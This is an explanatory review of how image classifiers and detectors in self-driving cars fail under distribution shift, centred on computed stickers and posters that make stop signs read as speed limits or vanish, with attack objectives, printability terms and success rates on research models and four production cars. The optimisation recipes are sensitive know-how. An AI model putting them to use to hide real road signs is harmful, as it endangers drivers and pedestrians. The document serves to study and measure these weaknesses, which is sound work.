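# Brittleness of machine perception under distribution shift: altered road signs and self-driving cars

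## What does it mean to call machine perception brittle?

Machine perception is the use of artificial intelligence to turn the output of cameras and other sensors into statements about the world, such as "there is a stop sign ahead". Researchers call a perception system brittle when it does well on familiar input but makes large mistakes on input that differs in ways most people would hardly notice or care about. Nearly all perception systems today are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters, that a computer sets by working through examples.

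The usual example is a real stop sign that Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) altered with black and white stickers in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. A person who looks at it sees a defaced stop sign, but a neural network classified it as a Speed Limit 45 sign. The two networks in the study were 91% and 95.7% accurate on ordinary test photographs. It is unclear what those percentages measured if a few stickers could make them so misleading.

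### What a test score measures

To a computer, an image is a grid of numbers giving the brightness of each pixel in each colour. A classifier is a model that takes such a grid, already cropped to a single object, and gives it one label from a fixed list. Its builders start with a large set of hand-labelled images. A training program runs an image through the classifier, compares the output with the right label and computes a loss, a number that grows with the size of the mistake. It then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process over the whole set many times. Nobody tells the classifier that stop signs have eight sides, so it learns whatever regularities in the pixels happened to lower the loss.

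A network could score perfectly on its training images by memorising them, so its builders test it on labelled images held back from training. This test set works like an opinion poll, because a random sample is good evidence about the population it came from. If a network scores 99% on 1,000 test images, the standard error is about 0.3 of a percentage point, and more images would make it smaller. But the score is poor evidence about images from a different population, just as a poll of Norwegians is poor evidence about what Peruvians think, and adding more test images from the original population does not help.

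Statisticians describe the population of images as a probability distribution, which specifies how often each kind of image occurs. A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it receives in use. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) points out that most widely used datasets draw their training and test images from the same distribution, so their test scores don't measure how well a model handles a shift.

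The shift can be subtle. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers have long used to compare classifiers. Another group later gathered a second test set, ImageNetV2, to reproduce the first. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) ran 78 standard ImageNet models on both sets in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, and every model scored lower on the new one, although people do about equally well on both.

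### Three ways to count errors

Write $f$ for the classifier, $x$ for an image, $y$ for its true label and $P$ for the training distribution. The expected error under $P$ is the chance that $f$ mislabels an image that comes at random from $P$:

$$\mathrm{Err}_P(f)=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[f(x)\neq y\big]$$

An ordinary test score estimates one minus this quantity. For some other distribution $Q$ (winter photographs, worn signs, the signs of another country) the formula is the same with one letter changed:

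$$\mathrm{Err}_Q(f)=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[f(x)\neq y\big]$$

Each $Q$ has its own number, so the claim that a model is "robust to distribution shift" is incomplete unless it specifies the shift.

The remaining measure lets someone interfere. A perturbation, $\delta$, is a change made to the input, whether in its pixels or on the physical object. Let $S$ be the set of changes that the rules allow, for instance every change that moves no pixel's brightness by more than 3%, or every pattern that fits inside a few sticker-sized rectangles. Then the expected error under the worst perturbation in $S$ is

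$$\mathrm{Err}_S(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)\neq y\}\Big]$$

The bracketed term equals 1 if at least one change in $S$ produces a wrong label. One minus this error is the robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model labels correctly even under the worst change in $S$. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses the same expression with the loss in place of the count of errors.

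When the maximum is inside the average, as here, the attacker can choose a different change for each image. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), which compares ordinary, average-case and worst-case accuracy, writes the worst case outside the average. Read literally, that requires a single change that does the most damage across all images, which is a harder task for the attacker.

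The three measures can differ widely, as an invented example shows. A county photographs its 1,000 road signs on clear days, in conditions that match the training data, and the classifier labels 990 correctly, an accuracy of 99%. After a snowfall, the county photographs the same signs again, and the classifier labels 850 correctly, or 85%. Then someone with a copy of the classifier searches $S$ for a change to each clear-day photograph that produces a wrong label. The search succeeds on 940 of the 990 photographs that were labeled correctly. The ten that were mislabeled still count as errors because $S$ includes making no change. That leaves 50 photographs, a robust accuracy of 5%.

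All three numbers describe the same network with the same parameters. The 99% and the 5% can both be true because $S$ is enormous and it takes only one member of $S$ to fool the network. If only one change in a billion fools the network on a given photograph, random changes will almost never reveal the weakness, while a directed search may find it in seconds. The 5% also depends on how good the search is. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) warn in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that reported scores of this kind can be too high, because failing to find a change that fools the network does not prove that none exists.

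### Bad weather and bad intentions

A natural shift is a distribution shift that nobody designed to cause errors, such as snow or wear on a sign, an odd camera angle or a move to a new country. An adversarial example is an input that someone has designed to make a model err. For Gilmer and colleagues, the change may be large or small, visible or not, as long as an adversary supplied the input. Measurements under natural shift use typical inputs in new conditions, so they help estimate how often a system will fail. An adversarial example may never occur in ordinary driving, but it shows that a failure exists and that someone looking for it can find it.

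Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and found that robustness to artificial changes, including adversarial ones, often carried over little or not at all to unmodified photographs from new sources. Hendrycks and Dietterich built a benchmark by digitally adding 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, fog and snow, to ordinary photographs at five levels of severity. Such images fall between adversarial and natural ones, because they are artificial but nobody searched for the version that would fool a particular network. The German specification DIN SPEC 92001-2 also defines corruption robustness separately from adversarial robustness, according to *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024).

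Brittleness refers to how a model handles a shift in the distribution of its inputs, not to the shift itself, which may do no harm. Koh and colleagues considered a set of driving images from different locations for their benchmark but left it out because moving between locations caused no appreciable drop in object recognition.

The modern study of adversarial examples in image networks goes back to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013). They took images that a network classified correctly and looked for the smallest change $r$ to each image $x$ such that $f(x+r)=l$, where $f$ was the network's classification and $l$ was a wrong label of their choosing. They searched by optimisation, using the calculus that normally adjusts a network's parameters during training to adjust the image's pixels instead. The method worked on every image they tried.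 AlexNet, a leading network of the time, classified a random selection of the altered photographs as "ostrich", although they all looked unchanged to a person.

Small changes designed to fool an image classifier can cause more errors than much heavier random noise. In a test on handwritten digits, a classifier still got 51% of the answers right when the noise was so heavy that a person could hardly read the digits, but it got none right after designed changes about a sixteenth as large.

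Szegedy and colleagues also found that adversarial examples can transfer, meaning that an example designed to fool one model also fools another. Across pairs of digit classifiers, examples made for one network caused error rates from 2% to 87% in another, and some fooled networks trained on an entirely separate set of images. Transfer matters because an attacker often cannot inspect the target. Security researchers call an attack white-box if the attacker knows the model's internals and black-box if the attacker does not. Carmakers do not publish their networks, so an attack on a car on sale will normally be black-box. The attacker's knowledge is one part of a threat model, which is a full statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change.

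### When an error is gross

None of the three formulas distinguishes a bad mistake from a forgivable one. Mistaking a 30 for a 35 in thick fog adds as much to the count as mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit in broad daylight. The stop sign error is gross partly because the label is so far from the truth that a driver who believed it would carry on through the junction, and partly because a person finds the case easy. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that snow, blur and pixelation do not confuse people, even in new combinations, so a network's errors on such images cannot be excused as the result of ambiguity.

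Errors are harder to catch when a model makes them with high confidence. A typical classifier gives each possible label a score between 0 and 1, and the scores add up to 1 even when the image resembles nothing on the list of labels. Training does not guarantee that answers with a score of 0.95 are right 95% of the time. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) reported that small worst-case changes to an input led networks to give wrong answers with high confidence. Its best-known picture, reproduced in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019), shows a panda that still looks like a panda after the change but gets the label "gibbon". An engineer can set a system to ignore answers with low scores, but this does not remove errors with high scores.

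### From the camera to the brakes

Several steps lie between a car mislabelling a road sign and making a wrong manoeuvre. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical design of an automated vehicle as a chain. Sensors collect data, a mapping stage works out where the car is, perception finds and names the objects around it, prediction estimates where they will go, planning picks a path, and control works the steering and brakes.

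The camera captures a stream of whole scenes, and the sign may be a small part of each. A detector finds objects in the scene, draws a box around each and labels it. In some designs, a separate classifier then names what is in the box. Finding the sign and naming it are different tasks, so an alteration that disrupts one may not disrupt the other.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four car models on sale in the United States and concluded that commercial systems commonly store a detected sign's type and position until the car has passed the sign, however long that takes. Ordinary object tracking typically discards a detection within three seconds. Against a system with this memory, a hiding attack, which tries to keep a real sign from being detected, has to succeed at every moment when a detection could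 be stored, whereas an appearing attack, which tries to make the system detect a nonexistent sign, needs to succeed only once.

Map data may provide a check on the camera, though not always a decisive one. The European Union's rules on intelligent speed assistance, published in the Official Journal of the European Union (2021), allow systems to use camera observation, map data and machine learning, but according to a recital, real numerical speed limit signs should take precedence over other information in the vehicle. If the camera misreads such a sign, a correct map may therefore not be allowed to override the camera.

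The sign recognition system a buyer gets consists of the detector, the memory and whatever displays or acts on the result. In many cars, the system only shows a symbol on the dashboard and the driver decides what to do. Some systems can also control the car. Tesla's owner guidance page *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control* describes a feature that uses forward-facing cameras and GPS data to slow the car to a stop while cruise control or automatic steering is on. Even with such a feature, a missed sign does not necessarily cause a crash. Gilmer and colleagues observe that signs blow over and that some junctions lack the sign they should have, so designers must build cars that cope with a missing stop sign whether or not anybody is attacking.

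The stages between camera image and driving action are becoming harder to separate. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe an industry-wide move to end-to-end systems, in which a single network, or several trained jointly, turns camera images into steering and acceleration. Tesla made the change in 2024 with version 12 of its driving software. A modular design is easier to debug because engineers can inspect each stage's output, whereas an end-to-end network may never produce an explicit "stop sign" label for them to check.

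"Stickers fool self-driving cars" can therefore mean four things: that stickers can fool a classifier, that they can fool a detector, that they can fool the sign display in a car, or that they will make a vehicle act dangerously. Each claim needs its own evidence. Eykholt and colleagues provide evidence for the claim about classifiers. They gave their networks signs already cropped from the scene and left attacks on detectors outside the scope of their paper.

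## How can a few stickers make a stop sign read as a speed limit?

A computer search produced the stickers in the stop sign experiment. The researchers named it Robust Physical Perturbations, and it looks for a pattern that fits on a real sign, survives printing and makes one particular classifier give one particular wrong answer from many distances and angles. The team first posted the study in July 2017 as *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Machine Learning Models*. Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues (2017) revised it as *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models*, and the final version, published in 2018, lists Eykholt first.

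### Getting a pattern through a camera

The altered images of 2013 existed only as computer files. Evtimov and colleagues point out that someone who can edit a file on its way into the network doesn't need a clever pattern, because they could swap in a different picture. Someone at the roadside can change only the sign. The camera then photographs it from different distances and angles and in different light, so faint details may be lost.

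Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, tested how much of the effect survives printing and photography. They altered ImageNet photographs to fool a classifier called Inception v3, printed them on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone held roughly straight on, and ran the cropped results through the same classifier. Their simplest method shifts every colour value by a fixed amount, in whichever direction raises the classifier's loss. With a shift of 16 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, the classifier got 36% of the photographed images right, against 80% for photographs of unaltered prints. A more refined method takes many small steps towards the label that the classifier considers least likely. It did far more damage when the classifier received the digital images directly, cutting accuracy to 1%, but accuracy recovered to 60%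 when the images were printed and photographed. Their explanation was that refined patterns depend on exact pixel values, which printing and photography disturb.

Kurakin and colleagues did not account for the camera when they designed their images, and they expected an attacker who did to have more success. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the test and supports their prediction. Ordinary digital changes no longer fooled the classifier once the images were printed, but when the search for changes accounted for printing distortions, accuracy on the photographed images fell to zero in many cases.

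*Robust adversarial inputs* (Athalye, 2017), a post for the AI company OpenAI, shows that a tiny change can stop an ordinary adversarial image from fooling a classifier. Athalye had altered a picture of a cat so that the classifier Inception v3 labelled it "desktop computer", but enlarging the picture by 0.2% restored the label "tabby cat". To make the image withstand such changes, he searched for a picture that fools the classifier on average over many random zooms, rotations, shifts and noise patterns.

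With solid objects the changes of view are harder to simulate, because turning an object hides some of its surface and reveals more. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) dealt with this in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* by making a 3D rendering program part of the search. Their objective is

$$\max_{x'}\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\log P(y_t\mid t(x'))-\lambda\, d(t(x'),t(x))\big]$$

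where $x$ is the original surface colouring, $x'$ the altered one, $t$ a random change of view, $y_t$ the wrong label that the attacker wants and $d$ a measure of how different the two versions look. The number $\lambda$ sets how much visible difference counts against a pattern. They used a 3D printer to make a turtle with a computed pattern on its shell and took 100 photographs from all around it. Inception v3 labelled it "rifle" in 82 of them, gave some other wrong label in 16 and recognised a turtle in two. A baseball designed to pass for an espresso did so in 59 photographs out of 100.

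The stop sign team drew on Kurakin and colleagues' finding that a printed change can survive being photographed but faint changes are easily lost, and chose patterns that a camera could easily pick up. How much the team drew on Athalye's averaging is harder to tell because the two groups were working at the same time, and Athalye and colleagues describe the stop sign study as concurrent. The objective in the alphabetical revision averages over real photographs of a sign. The published version adds simulated changes of view, which is the core of Athalye's method. Athalye and colleagues objected that taking and preparing many photographs of each object is laborious, and that the stop sign method has no clear extension to objects that aren't flat.

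### The objective, term by term

Suppose $x$ is a photograph of a stop sign, $f$ is the classifier and $\delta$ is the pattern to be found. The attacker picks a target label, $y^*$, here "Speed Limit 45". The simplest version of the search is

$$\min_{\delta}\ J\big(f(x+\delta),\,y^*\big)$$

$J$ is the same kind of loss used in training, except that it now measures how far the network's output is from the false label. It is usually minus the natural logarithm of the score the network gives that label. If the network gives Speed Limit 45 a score of 0.01, the loss is 4.6, and at a score of 0.64 the loss is 0.45. As in the 2013 attacks, the search adjusts the pattern and leaves the network's parameters unchanged.

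Left like this, the search could paint a speed limit sign over the whole picture. A size penalty, $\lambda\lVert\delta\rVert_p$, discourages that. The expression $\lVert\delta\rVert_p$ is a norm, a single number for the total size of the change:

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_p=\Big(\sum_{i,j}|\delta_{(i,j)}|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

With $p=2$ this is ordinary distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels. A larger $\lambda$ penalizes changes more heavily and produces a fainter pattern.

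The pattern must also stay on the sign, because an attacker can't change the background. The team used a mask, $M$, a grid of ones and zeros the same size as the image. Multiplying $\delta$ by $M$ pixel by pixel erases the change wherever the mask is zero. The mask can cover the whole face of the sign, to make a poster, or just a few patches, to make stickers. The team shaped some masks like lettering or abstract art so that passers-by would take the result for vandalism.

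Printers cannot reproduce every colour that a screen can show, so a further term penalises unprintable colours. The team borrowed it from Sharif and colleagues, who had printed patterned spectacle frames that fool face recognition. If $P$ is the list of colours the printer can produce, the non-printability score is

$$\mathrm{NPS}(\delta)=\sum_{\hat p\in\delta}\ \prod_{p'\in P}|\hat p-p'|$$

For each colour $\hat p$ in the pattern, the formula multiplies together the distances from $\hat p$ to every printable colour. If $\hat p$ exactly matches a printable colour, one distance is zero, so the product is zero and that colour adds no penalty.

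The last step replaces the single photograph with $k$ views of the sign, some of them real photographs from different distances and angles and some with simulated changes. The complete objective is

$$\min_{\delta}\ \lambda\lVert M\cdot\delta\rVert_p+\mathrm{NPS}(M\cdot\delta)+\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}J\big(f(x_i+T_i(M\cdot\delta)),\,y^*\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is one view of the sign, and $T_i$ shifts, scales or tilts the pattern to match how the sign appears in that view.

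Suppose one pattern gives Speed Limit 45 a score of 0.90 in a close view and 0.01 in a distant one. Its losses are 0.11 and 4.61, an average of 2.36. Another pattern scores 0.50 in both views, for an average loss of 0.69. The search selects the second pattern, even though the first is better up close, because a near-total failure in any one view raises the average loss so much.

### Two small networks

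The team attacked two classifiers. They built one themselves, LISA-CNN, because they knew of no publicly available classifier for American road signs. Its three convolutional layers slide small filters across an image to pick out local patterns such as edges and corners. The training and test images came from LISA, a collection of American sign images in 47 categories, of which the team kept the 17 with the most examples. That left 1,387 images for testing and 4,083 for training, 114 of which showed a Speed Limit 45 sign. LISA-CNN labelled 91% of the test images correctly.

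LISA-CNN takes in every image at 32 by 32 pixels, so a sticker on a stop sign covers a handful of pixels. It also has no "none of these" label, so it must give every image one of its 17 labels.

The other network, GTSRB-CNN, was trained on a modified version of the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark and scored 95.7% on its test set. The target label for this network was Speed Limit 80, in kilometres per hour as on German signs.

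### Fifteen positions and a moving car

In the stationary test, the team photographed a sign with a phone from 15 combinations of distance and angle, at distances from 5 to 40 feet. At 5 feet they took five photographs, from straight on to 60 degrees to the side, and at 25 feet and beyond they photographed it only from straight on. An attack counted as successful at a position if the network labelled the clean sign correctly there and gave the altered sign the target label. For the drive-by test, they filmed the sign from a moving car and later ran every tenth frame through the network.

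They tried three designs against LISA-CNN: a full-size poster that looks like a faded stop sign, graffiti-style stickers in the shape of the words "LOVE" and "HATE", and a set of two black and two white rectangles, which they call abstract art. They also tested rectangles against GTSRB-CNN.

| Change to the stop sign | Network | Stationary photographs with the target label | Drive-by frames with the target label |
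|---|---|---|---|
| Faded-looking poster | LISA-CNN | 15 of 15 (100%) | 37 of 37 (100%) |
| Graffiti-style lettering | LISA-CNN | 10 of 15 (66.67%) | no figure |
| Abstract rectangles | LISA-CNN | 15 of 15 (100%) | 28 of 33 (84.8%) |
| Abstract rectangles | GTSRB-CNN | 12 of 15 (80%) | 28 of 32 (87.5%) |

The best-known number from the study, 84.8%, belongs to the rectangles. It says nothing about the lettering, which has no drive-by result at all.

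The percentages are less exact than they look. With only 15 photographs, each one changes the result by almost seven percentage points. Frames from a single drive also resemble one another, so 33 of them provide less information than 33 independent trials would. The rectangles' perfect stationary score came after a manual adjustment, in which Evtimov and colleagues noticed that the rectangles looked too narrow in photographs taken from the side and made the physical stickers wider.

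The lettering failed only in photographs taken from 10 feet or less. Of those eight, the network labelled three as Speed Limit 45, four as Stop and one as Yield. It labelled all seven photographs from 15 feet and beyond as Speed Limit 45. The correct readings at close range would come too late for most cars. Evtimov and colleagues give a minimum stopping distance of about 5 feet at 10 miles per hour and about 45 feet at 30, so a car travelling at 30 would have to recognise the sign before it reached the farthest of the 15 positions.

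The method could also make the network read another sign as a stop sign. The team printed a poster of a Turn Right sign with only the arrow faintly altered. LISA-CNN mislabelled it in all 15 photographs, as Stop in ten and as Added Lane in five. The team guessed that warning signs look so alike that a small change is enough to make the network mislabel them.

### How sure the network was

Evtimov and colleagues published the two highest-scoring labels at every position. These five rows show how much the scores varied:

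| Position | Poster | Lettering | Rectangles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 feet, 0° | Speed Limit 45 (0.86), Added Lane (0.03) | Stop (0.40), Speed Limit 45 (0.27) | Speed Limit 45 (0.64), Lane Ends (0.11) |
| 5 feet, 45° | Speed Limit 45 (0.80), Stop (0.09) | Yield (0.21), Stop (0.20) | Speed Limit 45 (0.37), Stop (0.31) |
| 10 feet, 30° | Speed Limit 45 (0.93), Stop (0.01) | Stop (0.34), Speed Limit 45 (0.26) | Speed Limit 45 (0.47), Stop (0.30) |
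| 15 feet, 0° | Speed Limit 45 (0.81), Lane Ends (0.05) | Speed Limit 45 (0.54), Stop (0.22) | Speed Limit 45 (0.79), Stop (0.05) |
| 40 feet, 0° | Speed Limit 45 (0.78), Lane Ends (0.04) | Speed Limit 45 (0.54), Stop (0.21) | Speed Limit 45 (0.68), Stop (0.14) |

The poster produced confident errors, with an average score of 0.81 for the false label. The rectangles averaged 0.62, while the clean sign averaged 0.97 for Stop. With the rectangles at 5 feet and 45 degrees, the false label beat the true one by only 0.06, but this still counts as a full success in the 100% success rate. On the Turn Right sign, one photograph counted as a success with a top score of just 0.15.

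Ignoring every answer with a score below 0.80 would remove all 15 wrong answers on the rectangles and usually keep the right answer on a clean sign, but ten of the 15 wrong answers on the poster would still pass. Where the wrong answer was removed, the car would no longer register a speed limit of 45, but it still wouldn't detect the stop sign. An attacker who knew about the threshold could also search for a pattern that produces a wrong answer with a high enough score.

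### Conditions that favoured the attack

The attack was white-box, meaning the team had the parameters of both networks. The search needs them to calculate which way to adjust each pixel. Kurakin and colleagues had shown that a few of their printed images also fooled a phone app running a different model, so an attack can transfer to another model through a camera, but that demonstration included too few images to estimate a success rate.

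The team also cropped the signs by hand so that each photograph matched the framing of the images used in the search. A detector won't always frame signs so precisely. When the team tried the rectangles with looser crops, LISA-CNN gave the target label in 70% of cases and a wrong label of any kind in 90%. For GTSRB-CNN, the figures were 60% and 100%. With looser crops, the networks more often gave a wrong label that the attacker hadn't chosen, but they still rarely gave the correct one. For a driver approaching a junction, missing the stop sign may matter more than which sign the network identifies instead.

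Both networks were small classifiers, and neither was part of a vehicle. The car in the drive-by test carried a camera past the sign, but nothing in the car read the sign or acted on it. Some early coverage did not make this distinction. Autoblog (2017) reported that the researchers had worked out how to "hack self-driving cars", and the security news site SC Media wrote that the lettering "fooled the vehicles two-thirds of the time", although that figure is the share of 15 photographs to which LISA-CNN gave the target label. The UW Tech Policy Lab at the University of Washington, where some of the researchers worked, was more careful. It wrote that a driverless car *might* identify such a sign as something else, and that the work aimed to find security problems so that cars can be made safer.

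Within months, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) disputed whether the result extended beyond classifiers. In 2024, Wang and colleagues observed that studies of such attacks had still generally tested academic models, leaving the attacks' effect on commercial systems largely unclear.

Evtimov and colleagues made the stickers look like vandalism so that people would dismiss them. They published photographs of defaced stop signs from real streets to show how common such markings are, but left future studies to test whether their own altered signs would make anyone suspicious.

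The stickers in the experiment were designed by calculating which marks would raise a particular network's score for Speed Limit 45, so the result doesn't show that ordinary graffiti turns stop signs into speed limits. The experiment mainly compared the altered sign with a clean one. A comparison with a sign that had similar stickers in arbitrary places would have been more informative, because it would separate the effect of the computed pattern from the effect of covering part of the sign. Finding out how often real graffiti and wear cause errors would require measurements on signs that nobody altered to deceive a network.

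## Do altered signs fool detectors and the cars people buy?

A car's camera system has to find a sign before it can read it, and in 2017 it was far from clear that a printed pattern could disrupt that step. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) thought it probably couldn't. They altered 100 photographs of stop signs so that YOLO, a popular detector that finds and labels objects in a single pass, would miss the sign in each one. They then printed the results on A4 paper and photographed the pages from 0.5 metres and 1.5 metres, which they judged equivalent to viewing a full-size sign from a few metres away.

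At the shorter distance, YOLO detected 29% of the signs altered with the most effective of their three attacks, against 65% of clean prints. At the longer distance, it detected 27% of the altered signs and 28% of the clean ones, so the pattern made almost no difference. Lu and colleagues concluded that a car would misread such a sign only over a short stretch of its approach, and would make the right decision most of the time.

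This was weaker evidence than the title suggests. YOLO missed most of the clean signs at the longer distance, so an attack had few detections left to prevent. The group had also computed each pattern for a single view, rather than averaging over many views as Athalye did for his cat picture. One of their own results also counts against the title's claim. Some coarser patterns, computed to fool a classifier, worked better from farther away. At 1.5 metres, YOLO detected 7% of those signs, compared with 30% of clean prints.

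In October 2017, for *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, the same group ran two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the photographs and videos that Evtimov and colleagues had published from the sticker experiment. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that might contain an object and then classifies each one. Both detectors found every altered stop sign in the photographs. In the videos, both detected the poster and the stickered sign about as well as they detected real stop signs. The group published sample frames and videos but no counts, arguing that effects this strong made significance testing pointless.

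They offered several reasons for the difference between classifiers and detectors. The sticker team had cropped each sign closely, whereas a detector has to draw its own box, usually imprecisely. A common scoring rule accepts a box if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the area that the two cover together. A box of the right size can be off to one side by a third of a sign's width and still pass, so a pattern may turn up in many different places within the box. An attacker may also have to change more pixels to fool YOLO, because each of its predictions draws on at least 64 by 64 pixels, while the sticker team's classifiers used 32 by 32. YOLO uses pixels outside the box too, which may show the context around the sign.

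These reasons are plausible, but the experiment didn't test any of them separately. It tested whether stickers that Evtimov and colleagues had computed to fool their own classifiers would also fool other models. The stickers were meant to make a sign read as a speed limit, which wasn't among the 80 kinds of object the detectors could recognize. They didn't fool the two detectors tested, but a pattern computed for a detector might, and the group was careful to say that detectors might not be immune.

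### Patterns computed for detectors

The sticker team replied by changing the search. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, aimed at YOLO v2, which divides an image into a grid of 19 by 19 cells and predicts five boxes for each cell. That makes 1,805 boxes, any one of which may report a stop sign. A pattern that fools one box is useless if its neighbour still reports the sign, so they replaced the old loss with the highest stop sign score anywhere in the image:

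$$J_d(x)=\max_{s,\,b}\ P(s,b,\text{stop sign}\mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the scene, $s$ is a grid cell and $b$ is a box in that cell. Minimising $J_d$ lowers the sign's highest score across all the boxes, until every box's score for the sign is below the detector's threshold.

Their early patterns failed when the sign moved elsewhere in the picture. They fixed this by placing and rotating the sign at random throughout the search. They also penalised differences between neighbouring pixels instead of the overall size of the change, because the old penalty produced speckled patterns that worked poorly from a distance.

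The tests used a poster covering the whole face of the sign and a pair of rectangular stickers, one near the top and one near the bottom. Each video began 30 feet from the sign and ended when the sign left the camera's view. The table gives the share of frames in which the detector detected no stop sign.

| Detector and setting | Poster | Stickers |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2, indoors | 202 of 236 (85.6%) | 210 of 247 (85.0%) |
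| YOLO v2, outdoors | 156 of 215 (72.5%) | 146 of 230 (63.5%) |
| Faster R-CNN, indoors | 189 of 220 (85.9%) | 146 of 248 (58.9%) |
| Faster R-CNN, outdoors | 84 of 209 (40.2%) | 47 of 249 (18.9%) |

The attack on YOLO was white-box, while the Faster R-CNN rows measure how well the attack transferred. Outdoors, Faster R-CNN still missed the sign in 40.2% of frames with the poster, but in only 18.9% with the stickers. Even these rates may overstate the attack's effect. The version of Faster R-CNN tested reports an object only if its score is at least 0.80, so a detection with a score of 0.75 counts as a miss. The table also has no row for an unaltered sign, so it is hard to know how often the detectors would have missed the sign anyway.

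In *ShapeShifter*, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) computed patterns to fool the Faster R-CNN detector, averaging over random sizes, angles and backgrounds. They changed only the red part of the stop sign so that the white lettering stayed readable. For comparison, they stood each printed sign next to a real stop sign in a parking lot and filmed both while driving towards them at 5 to 15 miles per hour.

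Faster R-CNN correctly identified the real sign in every frame of all three videos, but the altered signs in only one of 1,217 frames. A pattern meant to be labeled as a person got that label in 190 of 405 frames, and one meant to be labeled as a sports ball did in about 160 of 445. In most of the remaining frames, the detector reported nothing where the altered sign stood. Distance and poor light can't explain these failures, because they affected the real sign equally.

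A printed sign can fool a detector, but Chen and colleagues had full access to the model and covered the whole red area with conspicuous patterns. They also ran seven other detectors on 15 indoor photographs of the sign that wasn't designed to be mistaken for any particular object. Six found a stop sign in all 15, and the seventh found one in 12. The "person" sign fooled these detectors more often, but each still found a stop sign in at least one of its 15 photographs, and at least one detector found it in all 15.

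The attacked detector also correctly found the stop sign in four photographs of signs that had not been altered with a computer. The photographs illustrated graffiti, stickers, weather and a foreign language, and the detector's scores were 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.64. Four hand-picked photographs can't give an error rate, but they suggest that the detector failed on the attacked signs because of the computed pattern, not because the signs looked unusual.

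### Cars on sale

In an early demonstration on production cars in 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee stuck a short strip of black tape on a 35 mph sign to lengthen the middle stroke of the 3. Two 2016 Teslas with a camera system from the supplier Mobileye read the sign as 85. With adaptive cruise control on, a car began to speed up towards the false limit. However, the test used only one altered sign and hardware that was already old, and the tape also made the 3 look more like an 8 to people.

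Few earlier academic studies tested altered signs on cars. Wang and colleagues list two, from 2022 and 2024, each of which used a single car model and tried each attack once. Their own study, which they presented at a security conference in 2025, is much broader. They borrowed or rented four of these five cars: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, they don't reveal which model they left out or which result belongs to which car, and they call the cars C1 to C4.

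Wang and colleagues chose three published hiding attacks that had already shown some transfer between models. These were the detector attack by Eykholt and colleagues (2018) and the attacks by Zhao and colleagues (2019) and Jia and colleagues (2022). None of the three teams had released its code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks with the teams' advice. In the original test conditions, the rebuilt attacks were about as strong as the originals or stronger, succeeding 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7% of the time, compared with published rates of 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8%.

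The cars' own networks were secret, so the team computed each pattern on two public detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, and hoped it would transfer to the cars. They used stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. C1 recognises only stop signs, C3 and C4 only speed limit signs, and C2 both. Those five pairings of car and sign, with three attacks and two public detectors, gave 30 combinations.

The tests took place on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. The driver started about 50 metres from the sign and approached at 5 mph, three times for each combination. An attack succeeded if the car's display failed to show a stop sign before the car passed it, or a speed limit sign when the car passed it. Every car displayed the unaltered signs on every run.

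| Car and sign | Attack combinations that hid the sign | Did the car remember a sign after it was gone? |
|---|---|---|
| C1, stop | 0 of 6 | No |
| C2, stop | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| C2, speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C3, speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C4, speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |

Two of the 30 combinations (6.67%) worked, both hiding the stop sign from C2 on all three runs. One was Eykholt and colleagues' attack, computed on Faster R-CNN, and the other was Zhao and colleagues' attack, computed on YOLO v5. Jia and colleagues' attack had fooled an unnamed car in the original paper, but it didn't fool any of these four.

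Wang and colleagues compare the 6.67% with an average transfer rate of 51.6% in the three original papers. The individual rates were 18.9%, 46.1% and 89.8%, and the lowest is the outdoor sticker result on Faster R-CNN from the table of frame counts above. But the older rates are based on a model's outputs, while the 6.67% is based on whole drives in which the display failed. An attack that hides a sign in half the frames scores 50% on the first measure and may well score zero on the second, so part of the drop comes from the change in measurement, not from greater robustness in the cars.

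The team also ran each combination only three times. An attack that works half the time will fail all three runs one time in eight, so some of the 28 failures could be attacks that sometimes work. The team explains that testing 14 signs three times each already took more than two hours per car, and that the light would have changed during a much longer session.

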